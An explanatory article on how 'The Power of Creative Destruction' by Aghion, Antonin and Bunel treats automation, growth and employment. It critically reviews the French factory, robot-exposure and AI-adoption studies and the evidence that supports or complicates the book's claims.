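# Automation and jobs in "The Power of Creative Destruction" by Aghion, Antonin and Bunel

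## The book's argument about automation, growth and jobs

*The Power of Creative Destruction* is a book about economic growth by three French economists, Philippe Aghion, Céline Antonin and Simon Bunel. Odile Jacob published it in French in October 2020, and Harvard University Press published the English translation in April 2021. Aghion, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, teaches at the Collège de France and the London School of Economics. Antonin works at the OFCE, an economic research institute in Paris, and Bunel worked at the French statistics office, INSEE, when the book appeared. The three economists argue that machines constantly destroy particular jobs, but that an economy still ends up with more jobs and higher incomes, provided the state protects the people who lose out and keeps markets open to new firms.

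The book's title comes from Joseph Schumpeter, the Austrian economist who in 1942 described capitalism as a process of constant replacement. In a passage that John Mullin quotes in his 2021 review for the Richmond Fed, Aghion, Antonin and Bunel define creative destruction as the process in which innovations continually make existing technologies obsolete, new firms compete with existing ones, and new jobs replace existing ones. Automation, the use of machines or software for tasks that people did before, is one form of it.

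The book's theory of growth rests on three principles, which Guellec (2021), in *Will Capitalism Save the World?*, quotes from the French edition. First, knowledge accumulates, so every inventor builds on earlier inventions. Second, inventors need a reward, so patents and similar institutions must protect the profit from an innovation. Third, each innovation destroys the profits of whoever held the market before, so new firms must be free to enter. Protected profits and free entry conflict, because a firm that grew rich from one innovation has the means and the motive to keep out the next. Aghion, Antonin and Bunel place this contradiction "at the very heart of the growth process", and much of their policy advice is meant to manage it.

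Three of the fifteen chapters deal most directly with work. Chapter 3 contains the argument about automation. Its title in the French edition, *Le Pouvoir de la destruction créatrice*, is a question about whether we should fear technological waves. Chapter 11 covers how creative destruction affects people through unemployment, loss of status, health and happiness. In it, Aghion, Antonin and Bunel recommend Danish "flexicurity", which combines easy dismissal with generous support for the unemployed. Chapter 14 traces how the state became an investor in innovation and later an insurer against its harms. Chapter 3 fills only fifteen pages of the English edition, so much of the detail is in related research papers.

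### Three waves and the unemployment that did not come

The chapter begins with the puzzle of why steam power, electricity and information technology took so long to raise growth. Economists call these general-purpose technologies because each kept improving, spread to every industry and led to many further inventions. Aghion gives the dates in a later Collège de France lecture, *Les vagues technologiques* (2025). Thomas Newcomen sold the first steam engine in 1712, but faster growth in British income per head became visible only around 1830. American productivity accelerated about fifty years after Edison's light bulb of 1879. Engineers at Intel developed the microprocessor between 1969 and 1971. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the growth came in the 1990s.

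Aghion offers four reasons for the delay. Inventors must find secondary inventions that adapt a new technology to each industry, and the search takes people and money away from ordinary production. Firms have to reorganise. Users need practice before the technology becomes cheap and efficient. Households also adopt late. Rural families, for example, waited for electricity because the grid was expensive to extend.

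The electric factory, which the economic historian Paul David analysed in 1990, shows the need to reorganise most clearly. In early nineteenth-century mills, a water wheel turned one central shaft, which drove all the machines by belts. Steam engines later replaced the wheel, but the shaft remained. Switching to electricity without changing the layout saved some energy and gave better control of speeds, but it brought little other benefit, so few owners switched. The large gains came after small motors could power each machine separately and after Henry Ford, in the early 1910s, abandoned the shaft and arranged the factory around an assembly line. Buildings could now be light and single-storey, and a worker could stop one broken machine without stopping the rest. Electricity supplied less than 10% of the power in American manufacturing in 1899 and more than 60% in 1929.

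Fears about jobs accompanied all of this. In their survey *The Effects of Automation on Labor Demand*, Aghion, Antonin, Bunel and Jaravel (2022) begin the story in 1589, when workers opposed William Lee's machine for knitting stockings and Elizabeth I refused him a patent. In 1811 and 1812 the Luddites, English textile artisans, broke into mills and smashed the looms, and Parliament responded by making the offence punishable by death. John Maynard Keynes warned of "technological unemployment" in 1930, and Wassily Leontief wrote in 1952 that he could not see how industry would employ everyone who wanted a job. Mass unemployment did not follow, and Gordon (2021), in *How to Boost the Payoff from Innovation*, adds that the American unemployment rate was roughly the same in 1948, 1968, 2000 and 2019.

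This is good evidence against the prediction that machines will leave an ever larger part of the population without work. It is weaker evidence for anything else, because there have been only three completed waves and nobody can observe the same countries without them. The unemployment rate also leaves out people who have stopped looking for a job, and it doesn't measure pay. The book's dates suggest that the workers who lost their trades may not have been the ones who gained. If growth in Britain became visible around 1830, an artisan who lost a trade at thirty in 1812 was nearly fifty by then. Aghion notes in the lecture that the machines of that century mainly replaced skilled craftsmen, who had the most to lose.

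Later cases look similar. National employment can recover while some cities and regions do not. Gordon accepts that innovation has caused no net loss of American jobs in the long run, but considers short-run losses inevitable. He finds them worst in small and medium-sized cities, where a plant closure also hurts local services and lowers house prices, leaving families without the money they would need to move. Guellec points to northern France, Birmingham and Baltimore, where unemployment became entrenched across whole regions, and argues that nobody has yet identified policies that would revive them.

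### Two explanations of how jobs survive automation

Economists have two explanations for why jobs did not run out, which differ on what happens inside a firm that buys a machine. The survey with Jaravel calls them the "negative" and "positive" views.

On the negative view, the machine does the worker's task, so the firm needs fewer workers, which is called the displacement effect. The workers it lays off compete for other jobs and push wages down. New jobs then have to come from elsewhere in the economy, and the best-known account of how this happens is a 2016 model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. The model treats production as a range of tasks from simple to complex. Machines can do the tasks below a certain point, only people can do those above it, and people's productivity rises steeply with complexity. Innovators can either automate an existing task or invent a new, more complex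 one. If automation runs ahead, wages fall. Lower wages make it more profitable to invent tasks for people to do, and these new tasks replace the simplest old ones and bring jobs back. Under reasonable assumptions, the labour share, the part of income that goes to workers, returns to its earlier level.

On the positive view, automation makes a firm more productive, which allows it to lower its price for the same quality. It then sells more, at home and abroad, and needs more people to produce the larger output. This is the productivity effect, and whether it outweighs displacement depends on how strongly buyers respond to price. If a machine cuts the labour needed for each unit by a fifth, output must rise by 25% to keep employment level. If the price falls by 10%, sales must therefore grow by 2.5% for every 1% off the price, which economists call a demand elasticity of 2.5.

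A single firm can reach such a figure more easily than an industry can, because some of its new customers come from competitors. That part of the gain is business stealing, which harms the competitors' workers. A whole industry in one country can gain only from new demand or from customers taken from foreign firms. The survey's authors also accept the economist James Bessen's point that the expansion lasts only until the market is saturated.

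Both explanations allow for job losses, but the negative view predicts them at firms that automate, while the positive view predicts rising employment at those firms and falling employment at competitors that did not automate. Records of individual firms can test these predictions, but they cannot establish whether national employment rises or falls. The survey says explicitly that total demand for labour may fall if enough of the firms left behind shrink or close.

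Aghion has contributed to both views. The survey lists his 2017 model with Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones among those in which an automating firm cuts jobs. By the time of the book, he and his co-authors had moved to the positive view, largely because of their study of French factories. Bucci (2022), in *P. Aghion, C. Antonin, S. Bunel, The power of creative destruction*, summarizes the chapter as concluding that firms that automate usually end up as net creators of jobs.

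Aghion, Antonin and Bunel argue that workers are in more danger when their employer fails to automate than when it does. A firm that doesn't automate in time loses customers to rivals that did, and then it sheds workers or closes. They call this an eviction effect. Antonios Koumpias, who reviewed the book for the Independent Institute, cites figure 3.6 (pages 53 and 54 of the English edition), which shows that firms that do not innovate are more likely to go under as automation arrives.

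Koumpias thinks Aghion, Antonin and Bunel should have developed this part further, since what holds for single firms may not hold for an economy, and the objection is fair. The pattern is also hard to read as cause and effect. A firm already in decline has little money for machines and little reason to buy them, so it would lose jobs later even if automation had no effect on employment. The survey reports that Spanish firms which adopted robots were already larger and more productive than the others beforehand.

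### How automation raises growth, and what holds it back

The book's argument about jobs depends on its argument about growth, because firms can keep hiring only if people can afford to buy more. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) gives the fullest version of the growth argument, using a model that treats AI as the latest stage of automation, a process at least two centuries old.

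Aghion, Antonin and Bunel begin with the production of goods, using a simple model by Joseph Zeira. Output is Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α), where K is capital, L is labour, A is the general level of technology and α is the share of tasks that machines do. If technology improves at a rate g, output per worker grows in the long run at g/(1−α). Automation raises α. If g is 1%, an increase in α from one third to one half raises growth from 1.5% to 2% a year. Growth rises because a country can use its own output to add machines but not workers, so each automated task makes production less limited by the supply of labour.

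Simple as it is, the model fits history badly. It implies that growth and capital's share of income should both have climbed as automation spread, and in the United States both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. Aghion and the two Joneses repair it with an idea from William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that industries with fast-rising productivity tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Their prices fall, and spending shifts towards whatever remains slow and expensive to produce. If tasks complement one another, so that an abundance of one cannot make up for a lack of another, the weakest links set the pace. The ratio of capital's share of income to labour's is then

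(β/(1−β))^(1−ρ) × (K/L)^ρ

where β is the fraction of tasks automated and ρ is a negative number that expresses how poorly tasks substitute for each other. More automation raises the first term. More capital per worker lowers the second. In one simulation machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, until almost nothing is left for people, and yet workers still receive about two thirds of national income, because the little they do is indispensable. The result is fragile. It needs automation to be the only kind of technical progress, and if automation goes fast enough relative to investment, capital's share can approach 100%.

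Automation can also speed up the production of ideas, with much larger possible effects. Bucci reports that Aghion, Antonin and Bunel are optimistic in chapter 6 partly because information technology and AI improve the means of finding and spreading new ideas. The 2017 model treats research as a set of tasks too. Automating some of them once makes research more productive but in most versions leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged, because human researchers remain the bottleneck. Automating a further portion every year permanently raises growth, because the same number of researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. If machines take over every research task, growth accelerates without limit, and in the equations output becomes infinite in finite time.

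Whether growth accelerates modestly or explodes therefore depends on whether some essential step stays hard to automate. Jones (2026) keeps to this view in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, arguing that growth speeds up only once the vast majority of the weak links are gone, which delays the large gains. Since the book, Aghion and Bunel have estimated in *Ignore the doomsayers* that AI should add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth in the nearer term. They base this estimate on an analogy with earlier technological revolutions, and it is weaker for relying on very few cases.

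Aghion, Antonin and Bunel accept market power as a second limit. In Chapter 6, they argue that American growth has slowed since 2005, despite new technologies, because of the dominance of "superstar" firms. Information technology first helped these firms, which were the most efficient, to expand, and this raised productivity in the late 1990s. In the book's account, they then grew so dominant that others saw little profit in trying to innovate against them. Aghion, Antonin and Bunel therefore recommend a competition policy that considers whether new firms can still enter and innovate. Aghion and the two Joneses had found a related danger in an appendix to their paper. If some steps of research still need people, AI could slow growth or even end it by making it easier to take an innovator's business, which would discourage people from investing in innovation.

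Gordon doubts the superstar explanation. Productivity slowed as much at the leading firms as at other firms, and from 2010 to 2019 it stagnated throughout American manufacturing, including in many industries that have no superstar firm. The number of robots doubled over the same decade. This is a problem for the book's account of jobs as well as its account of growth, because the productivity effect can lower prices and lead to new hiring only if the machines raise productivity.

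## What French factory records show

The book's claim that firms add jobs when they automate rests mainly on a study of French factories that Aghion, Antonin and Bunel wrote with Xavier Jaravel of the London School of Economics. *What Are the Labor and Product Market Effects of Automation?* (2020) covers French manufacturing from 1994 to 2015, with a sample of 19,448 plants, 16,227 firms and 245 industries. A plant is a single site, and a firm may own several. The four economists used administrative records of the hours, pay and occupations of each plant's workers, and of each firm's sales and balance sheet. The average plant employed 157 people.

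They estimated the effect on jobs separately for plants, firms and whole industries, because a firm may add jobs by taking business from a French competitor.

### Two ways to count machines

No French agency records automation directly, so Aghion and colleagues used two indirect measures. One is the value in euros of the industrial equipment on a firm's balance sheet. Every firm reports this value, and such equipment makes up 59% of all capital in manufacturing. But the measure is very broad and includes, for example, forklifts, which need a driver and do not carry out a fixed set of tasks.

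The other substitute is the power of a plant's electric motors. Since 1983, INSEE has surveyed how plants use electricity, and Aghion and colleagues counted only the part that drives motors in the production process. This includes conveyors, robotic arms and pasta machines, but excludes heating, cooling, computer servers and anything that runs on a battery, such as electric forklifts. Because a plant also uses more electricity when it runs its old machines for longer, they measured its peak capacity for motor power, which should change only after a major investment.

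Many other researchers count industrial robots instead. In France the motor vehicle industry had almost 60% of them, so a study of French robots largely covers car factories. Motor power is spread much more evenly across industries, with chemicals, rubber, paper, glass and food as the heaviest users. Robots also account for less than 0.3% of firms' spending on equipment, according to an estimate by Efraim Benmelech and Michał Zator that Aghion and colleagues cite in a later version.

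However, the broad measures don't show whether a machine took over anyone's task. If a food company built a second production line identical to its first, it would buy motors and hire people to run them. Both measures would count that as automation, although no worker's job had changed.

### Employment after a plant automates

In a first, simple comparison, Aghion and colleagues ranked plants by how much their motor power, their measure of automation, grew between 1995 and 1998, and followed the top and bottom halves until 2013. Sales rose by 100% in the top half and 80% in the bottom half, and the number of high-skilled workers grew by about 120% and 100% respectively. The number of low-skilled workers fell in both groups, by about 33% in the top half and 45% in the bottom half.

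For every 100 low-skilled jobs in 1995, about 67 remained at the plants that automated more and 55 at the others. The study's summary reports a positive effect on employment "even for unskilled industrial workers", but this effect is relative to plants that automated less, and low-skilled employment fell in both groups.

The comparison may also reflect differences that existed before the machines arrived. Aghion and colleagues therefore ran an event study, which compares employment before and after a change in automation. Their equation is

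L(i,t) = Σ δ(k)·ΔM(i,t−k) + μ(i) + λ(s,t) + ε(i,t)

where L is employment at plant i in year t, and ΔM is the change in motor power k years earlier. The term μ absorbs whatever is permanently different about a plant, λ absorbs whatever happens to its whole industry in a given year, and ε is the unexplained remainder. Each δ gives the total response of employment k years after the change. Because k runs from −10 to 10, the equation also shows whether employment was already rising before the plant automated. It was not.

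The estimated elasticity, the percentage change in employment that goes with 1% more automation, is 0.2 immediately and 0.4 after ten years. A plant with 100 workers that automates 10% more would have about 102 workers immediately and 104 after ten years, if it would otherwise have stayed at 100. But the average plant in the sample was losing about four jobs a year. If the plant would otherwise have shrunk to 80 workers over the decade, the estimate implies it would have about 83.

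High-, medium- and low-skilled employment all responded to a similar degree, and relative wages did not change. The result also held when Aghion and colleagues compared only plants of the same firm in the same year, which rules out explanations such as a new chief executive or a firm-wide surge in orders.

A decision to expand a particular plant could raise both its motor power and its employment. Aghion and colleagues tested for this by replacing motor power in their analysis with electricity for heating, and then with fuel, gas and other energy for production. Neither was related to employment. If plants were simply getting bigger, their use of other energy would probably rise along with their workforce, so the test is fairly reassuring. But an extra production line needs motors more than heating, and the economists say that an increase in demand at the moment of investment could still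 explain part of the result.

### Using foreign suppliers to isolate cause and effect

Ideally, an economist would give randomly chosen firms a discount on machines and see whether they hired more than other firms. Aghion and colleagues looked for something similar in trade records. Foreign machine makers improve at different times. Italian suppliers gained market share in the French textile industry in the 1990s, German suppliers in the car industry in the 2000s, and Dutch suppliers in the food industry in the 2010s. A supplier that gains market share has probably become cheaper for the same quality. French firms also tend to stay with the same supplier. Those that imported machines for 15 years kept the same main supplier for 12.1 of those years on average. A food company that already bought Dutch machines therefore benefited more from Dutch improvements than a competitor that bought elsewhere.

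Economists call this a shift-share design. For each firm, Aghion and colleagues calculated

Z = Σ s(n)·g(n)

where s(n) is the share of the firm's machine imports that came from country n five years earlier, and g(n) is the later growth of that country's machine sales to the firm's industry. Suppose a firm bought 60% of its machines from Germany and 40% from Italy, and German sales then grew by 20% and Italian sales by 5%. Its Z is 14%. The economists estimated how much Z raised automation and how much it raised employment, and divided the second by the first. Only the automation that came from better suppliers enters the result.

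The elasticity of employment was 0.341, with a standard error of 0.121. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.58, so the effect is very probably positive, but its size is uncertain. With different sets of controls, the estimate ranged from 0.276 to 0.430. Sales rose too, with elasticities between 0.35 and 0.56. The labour share of sales did not change detectably.

If the design works, Z should not predict changes in employment before the suppliers improved. Aghion and colleagues found no significant relationship between Z and earlier job growth, but the standard errors were around 0.2, so the test could have missed an earlier difference as large as the effect itself. Another weakness was that they measured the suppliers' progress using French imports, which also rise when a French industry is doing well for reasons of its own. In later versions they used imports by Switzerland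 and the other EU countries instead, and the estimate for firms barely changed.

### Industries, prices and foreign competitors

For whole industries, the elasticity of employment with respect to automation was 0.406, or 0.275 after controlling for investment in other kinds of capital. The lower figure appears as 0.28 in the study's summary. French industries that automated more therefore employed more people than they otherwise would have, even after counting the French firms that lost customers.

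The average combines industries with very different results. Aghion and colleagues split the industries by the share of output they export, a measure of their exposure to international competition. The elasticity was 0.401 (standard error 0.124) in industries with above-median exposure and 0.111 (0.082) in those below the median, where it fell to 0.016 with the additional controls. The effect was positive and statistically significant in the more exposed industries, but the economists could detect neither a gain nor a loss in the others.

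The contrast is less certain than it looks, with only about 145 observations in each group. If the two estimates are independent, the gap of 0.29 is just under two standard errors, narrowly missing the usual threshold for significance. The correlations also use equipment on balance sheets, which includes forklifts, because the data on motors cover too few plants to aggregate by industry.

Prices provide a separate reason to think that foreign trade matters. For each 1% increase in automation, an industry's prices fell by 0.05% and its sales rose by 0.374%. Aghion and colleagues calculated how strongly buyers must respond to price for both figures to hold. In their model,

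change in sales = (σ − 1) × fall in price

where σ is the demand elasticity. They subtract 1 because each unit now brings in less money. The two measured figures require a σ of 8.48. The arithmetic works: (8.5 − 1) × 0.05 is 0.375, almost exactly the measured increase in sales. The match is no evidence for the model, though, because the economists obtained σ from those same two numbers. What they can test is whether buyers really are that sensitive to price.

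Goods from different industries are not close substitutes. If paper becomes slightly cheaper, people do not buy it in place of food, and estimates of σ between domestic industries are close to 1. If σ were 1, a price cut would leave sales unchanged. French paper and German paper are much closer substitutes. Christian Broda and David Weinstein estimated an average σ of 7.5 for competing versions of the same traded product, which would give a sales increase of 0.325%, not far below the measured increase. The extra sales are therefore plausible only if most of them come from foreign producers. Some of the jobs that go with those sales also come from foreign producers, but the study counts workers only in France.

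The figure of 8.48 is rough, because the confidence interval for the price effect (−0.016 to −0.084) allows any σ from about 5 to 24. All of these values are far above 1, so the conclusion about foreign competitors does not depend on the exact number.

Displacement is also visible in these results. If prices fell by 0.05% and sales rose by 0.374%, the quantity produced rose by about 0.42%, while employment rose by only 0.275%. Machines therefore reduced the labour needed per unit of output by about 0.15%, but the productivity effect was larger.

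Owners gained the most. Profits rose by 0.78% for each 1% increase in automation, while total pay rose by 0.23%. Aghion and colleagues describe the gains as "broadly shared across workers, consumers and firm owners", and all three groups did gain, though unequally.

### From "automation" to "modern manufacturing capital"

The four economists have revised the study several times since the book appeared. A December 2021 version by Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2021) kept the original title. By June 2022 they had replaced "automation" with a broader term and retitled the study *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics*. They explained that they wanted to study the effects of typical investments in machinery, rather than of one technology that everybody already regards as automation. The new title fits the data better, but the broader focus limits what the study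 can show about the book's claim, since an ordinary investment in machinery may replace very little human work.

They also used a stricter definition of automation, adapted from Acemoglu and Restrepo. It covers 185 categories of imported machines, including industrial robots, computer-controlled machine tools, automatic welders and automatic conveyors, and excludes hand-operated tools. Event studies with this list, with robots alone and with electric motors all showed that employment rose after an investment.

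In the shift-share design, Aghion and colleagues used the list only to identify which foreign suppliers had improved. They measured each firm's response by the total equipment on its balance sheet, so the resulting elasticities describe equipment in general, in firms that had access to better automation technology. To support their reading, they report that progress in automation machinery predicted French investment, while progress in more traditional equipment did not.

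| Version | Employment in firms | Employment in industries | Labour share in firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | 0.341 (0.121) | 0.275 (0.082) | No change found |
| December 2021 | 0.426 (0.084) | 1.011 (0.213) | No change found |
| June 2022 | 0.368 (0.126) | 0.932 (0.173) | Falls as a share of value added |

*Elasticities, with standard errors in brackets. The 2020 industry figure is a correlation. The later ones use the shift-share design.*

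The firm estimate barely changed between 2020 and 2022, but the industry estimate more than tripled. A larger effect for industries than for firms is odd, because business stealing among French firms should cancel out in industry totals. Aghion and colleagues describe the two 2022 figures as statistically indistinguishable, but the gap calculated from their results is about 2.6 standard errors if the estimates are independent, which would normally count as a clear difference. New firms account for part of the gap. Among firms that existed throughout, the industry elasticity was 0.588.

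An elasticity near 1 also means machines and jobs grew by nearly the same percentage. This would happen if cheaper machines simply led companies to open more factories of the existing kind. At the industry level, the economists found no clear rise in productivity and no clear fall in the labour share, so these results give little sign that machines were replacing labour.

The evidence of replacement is stronger inside firms. After a large investment, workers' share of value added (sales minus the cost of materials and other inputs) fell, most sharply in the first few years. Average wages stayed flat while output per worker rose, so workers' share shrank even as their number grew. In the shift-share design, the fall was significant only at the 10% level. The earlier 2020 figures for industries were consistent with this result. Value added rose by 0.51% for each 1% increase in automation, and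 total pay rose by less than half as much.

After buying machines, firms also created and eliminated more jobs, changed their mix of occupations and spent less on temporary workers. None of these changes followed investment in real estate. A firm's headcount can therefore rise while some of its workers, apparently including temporary staff, lose their jobs.

The 2022 version also contains direct evidence of business stealing within France. When a firm expanded its machinery by 1%, its own employment rose by 0.37% and employment at its French competitors fell by about 0.01%. The losses outweigh the gain if the competitors together employ more than about 36 times as many people as the firm does. In the 2020 data, the average industry had about 12,000 workers and the average firm 130, a ratio of more than 90. The event study gives a loss only a tenth as large, which would usually leave a net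 gain. Because these estimates differ so much, the firm-level results cannot show whether total employment rose or fell.

Exposed and sheltered industries still differed after the revision. From 1996 to 2017, the elasticity was 0.404 in industries with high import competition and a statistically insignificant 0.171 in the others. Individual firms showed no such difference, which fits the explanation, because a firm can always take customers from competitors, French or foreign. The required demand elasticity fell to 6.25. Aghion and colleagues added that their results do not show what happens to total employment across several countries.

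The later samples are less representative. The 2022 analysis of plants and firms covers only those that operated continuously from 1995 to 2017, so it leaves out any company that bought expensive machines and then went bankrupt during those years. The 2023 version has 1,599 firms and 2,773 plants, about a tenth as many firms as in 2020, according to *Increasing Investment in Capital Automation Would Help Manufacturing Workers* (2023), a commentary from ITIF, an American technology policy institute. Aghion and colleagues say that their main results are similar when they include firms that opened or closed, and their industry figures count such firms.

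The version INSEE released in June 2023 has the same main conclusions. Aghion and colleagues again found that industries gained jobs only where they faced import competition. No journal had published the study by mid-2026, more than six years after the first draft.

American evidence on similar machines is mixed. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of U.S. Manufacturing* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2025) found that between 1970 and 2007, industries more exposed to computer-controlled tools, which are also on the French study's list, became more productive but employed fewer production workers. The French economists' explanation could account for this, since American manufacturers sell more to a large home market and have fewer foreign customers to win. But a 2021 study by Mark Curtis and co-authors, which Aghion and colleagues cite, found that an American tax break for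 investment in equipment increased factory employment, including that of production workers. Foreign competition alone is therefore unlikely to explain why some investments in machinery add jobs and others remove them.

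## Does the finding hold for whole economies and for AI?

Aghion, Antonin and Bunel had evidence against their conclusion before the book appeared. According to Koumpias's review for the Independent Institute, the book begins with a link between automation and slower wage growth in aggregate data, then reverses that finding with data on individual firms. Koumpias objects that gains at single firms need not add up to gains for the economy. One way to test this is to count jobs across a whole area, including those at firms that bought no machines.

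### Robots in French employment zones

Aghion, Antonin and Bunel (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Growth and Employment*, did this for 297 French employment zones, areas in which most of the workforce both lives and works. They copied the method of an American study by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Robot makers report their sales by country and industry but not by town, so the three economists estimated each zone's exposure as

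E(c) = Σ s(c,i) × ΔR(i)/L(i)

where s(c,i) is the share of zone c's workers in industry i in 1994, ΔR(i) is the number of robots that industry added nationally by 2014, and L(i) is its workforce in thousands. Suppose a tenth of a zone's workers made cars, the car industry added 20 robots per thousand workers, and other industries added none. The zone's exposure would be 2. The French average was 1.16, against 4.64 in Germany.

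Because a French industrial slump could affect both robot purchases and jobs, the economists used only the part of French robot exposure that robot adoption in eight other European countries could predict. With all their controls, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.686 percentage points between 1990 and 2014. A thousand workers correspond to about 1,560 inhabitants, so each robot eliminated 10.7 jobs. France added about 20,000 robots, and the economists estimated a total loss of 214,000 jobs. Among people aged 25 to 54, those with the least education lost the most jobs, while the effect on people with a high-school diploma or a degree was not statistically significant. Aghion and colleagues partly blamed unsuitable labour-market and education policies.

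The method cannot establish the total of 214,000. Comparing zones shows whether exposed places did worse than others, but not how many jobs France lost, as Aghion and colleagues acknowledge in their 2022 survey. They also found that the result became statistically insignificant when they controlled only for each zone's share of manufacturing, though it became significant again with some fuller sets of controls. Manufacturing areas were losing jobs for several reasons, and it is hard to separate the effect of robots from the rest.

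Another reason for caution is that the estimate depends on the period studied. For 1990 to 2007, the estimated effect was only 0.438 points, or about seven jobs lost per robot. Adding the years to 2014 raised the estimated loss per robot by more than half, even though the number of French robots stagnated after 2007 and later fell slightly. Some of that extra loss may have come from the slump after 2008, which hit industrial areas hard.

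Four years later, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2023) found the opposite in *The local labor market effects of modern manufacturing capital*. Zones that invested more in modern machinery gained both jobs and pay. Their event study used detailed records of French manufacturing, so it did not need the robot study's assumption that an industry uses the same number of robots per worker everywhere.

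The 2022 survey offers a partial explanation for the difference. Engineers design robots specifically to replace human work, while broader measures of automation include machines that replace only some of it. Robots could therefore reduce employment in a region while ordinary machinery increases it. But rising orders could explain part of the 2023 result, as they could in the event study of French factories. The 2019 method guards better against this problem, but the 2023 method measures more accurately where the machines went, so the newer result doesn't simply correct the older one.

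### When a competitor buys robots

Firm records can show directly what happens to competitors. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, searched customs records, tax files, a government survey and suppliers' client lists for French manufacturers that bought robots between 2010 and 2015. They found 598 among 55,390 firms. These buyers were only 1% of the firms but employed 20% of the workers. Twelve of the 21 firms with more than 5,000 workers bought robots, but only 37 of the 34,280 firms with ten or fewer did.

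Over the five years, the adopters' value added grew by about 20% more than that of comparable firms, and their total hours worked by about 11% more. Workers' share of value added fell by 4.3 percentage points, and production workers became a smaller part of the workforce. When larger firms were given more weight, the employment gain was 5.4%. Acemoglu and his co-authors agree with the book about the firms that automate, which matters because he is the best-known critic of its optimism.

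They then measured how much of each firm's market belonged to competitors with robots. This share can differ between two firms in the same main industry because they sell different mixes of products. When competitors' adoption was 10 percentage points higher, a firm's employment fell by 2.5%. Its labour share did not change, which is consistent with the firm losing customers without changing how it produced.

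Acemoglu and colleagues combined the two effects:

0.035 × 0.20 − 0.250 × 0.156 ≈ −0.032

Adopters increased their employment by 3.5% and accounted for 20% of jobs, which added 0.7% to industry employment. A firm whose competitors all adopted would have lost 25% of its employment. Average exposure to adopting competitors was 15.6%, which reduced industry employment by 3.9%. On net, industry employment fell by 3.2%.

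This figure is less certain than the result for adopters. The 25% has a standard error of 10.7 points. If the two estimates are independent, the net loss is about 1.9 standard errors from zero, just short of statistical significance at the 5% level. With broader industry controls, the net loss shrinks to about 1.2%. Comparing whole industries directly gives losses of between 1.4% and 2.9%, none significant at the 5% level.

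The economists also had nothing like an experiment. Firms that expected to grow may have been more willing to buy robots, and Acemoglu and colleagues call the overall result a "negative association" in the published abstract. The sample contains only firms that were active throughout the five years, so it misses competitors that closed, which probably makes the losses look too small. It also leaves out jobs that cheaper goods may have created in other industries, which may make the losses look too large.

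The French factory study also finds that firms that invest grow while their competitors shrink. The studies differ on how much the competitors lose. Robots make up a tiny part of equipment spending, so industries could lose jobs to robots and still gain jobs from machinery as a whole.

### Does trade explain the differences between countries?

In the United States, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 commuting zones between 1990 and 2007. In their 2017 draft, as Aghion and colleagues report, they estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the employment rate by 0.37 percentage points, or 6.2 jobs lost per robot. In the later version, they reduced the estimate to 0.2 points, or roughly three jobs per robot. *Robots help some firms, even while workers across industries struggle* (Dizikes, 2020) gives a similar figure of "more than three". In their survey, Aghion and his co-authors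 give the lower percentage but still cite six workers per robot, which matches the older draft.

Wolfgang Dauth and co-authors found no effect of robots on total employment in Germany, where exposure to robots was about four times as high as in France. But they found fewer manufacturing jobs in exposed regions and lower pay for low- and medium-skilled workers.

In the 2022 version of their factory study, Aghion and colleagues suggest that their trade explanation for French industries could also help explain why results differ between countries. American firms would win new customers mostly from one another, while European firms would win more of theirs from abroad.

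Openness to trade does not explain the differences between countries well. France is more open to trade than the United States, yet the authors' own 2019 paper found a larger loss per robot in France using nearly the same method. The 2022 survey also cites a study of six European countries in which each robot displaced three or four workers, about the same as in the later American estimate. *Competing with Robots* covers French manufacturers, and at least 372 of its 598 robot adopters were exporters. Any jobs these exporters gained by winning foreign customers are already included in the total, which was still negative.

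Germany doesn't fit the trade explanation well either. If sales taken from foreign competitors had protected German workers, jobs should have held up in manufacturing, where the robots are. Instead, manufacturing jobs fell and other sectors made up the difference. Trade probably affects which industries gain, but it does not explain why one country loses jobs to robots and another does not.

### AI in French firms

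After the book, Aghion and Bunel studied AI with Xavier Jaravel and three other economists. Their paper, *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (2025), uses employment records from 2014 to 2022 to follow firms that had not adopted AI by 2017. By 2020, 232 of them had adopted it and 636 had not.

Employment and sales both grew by about 5% more at firms that adopted AI than at firms that didn't. The adopters were different from the start, with 108 employees on average, compared with 35 at non-adopters. Engineers made up 18% of their workers, compared with 6% at non-adopters.

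The economists also divided jobs by how many of their tasks AI might do and whether it would replace or assist the worker. Jobs with high exposure and a high risk of replacement grew, although they would be expected to shrink. The mix of job types within firms did not change. In the study's appendix, Aghion and colleagues conclude that an occupation's characteristics do not by themselves determine who gains or loses.

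What firms used AI for mattered more:

| Type of job | Uses with more jobs | Uses with fewer jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Highly exposed, replaceable | Production processes, computer security | Administrative processes (slight fall) |
| Highly exposed, assisted by AI | Production processes, personnel management | None reported |
| Little exposed | Production processes | Marketing and sales |

*Main patterns that Aghion and colleagues highlight for 2014 to 2022.*

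The pattern makes sense because better production can lower a product's price and bring in customers, while cheaper paperwork mostly reduces the need for people to do it. But the evidence for it is weak. Seven uses and three types of job make 21 comparisons from 232 adopters, and about one in twenty of them would look significant by chance even if AI had no effect.

The overall gain of 5% is also only an association. A firm may adopt AI because it expects to grow, and the economists acknowledge that changes in demand could explain part of the result. They reply that in their research on machinery, the same kind of comparison gave similar results to the shift-share design. That is somewhat reassuring, but firms may buy software for different reasons than machinery. The pandemic also complicates the comparison, which controls only for broad sectors. An online shop that used AI and boomed in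 2020 could be compared with an ordinary shop that had to close.

Aghion and Bunel's *What AI means for growth and jobs* cites this study of firms as evidence of what AI implies for "overall employment". Koumpias's objection applies here too. The American studies that Aghion and colleagues list differ in the same way as the research on robots. One found that AI raised employment at firms and in industries, but of the two that compared commuting zones, one found roughly no effect and the other a negative effect.

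### Acemoglu's case for small gains

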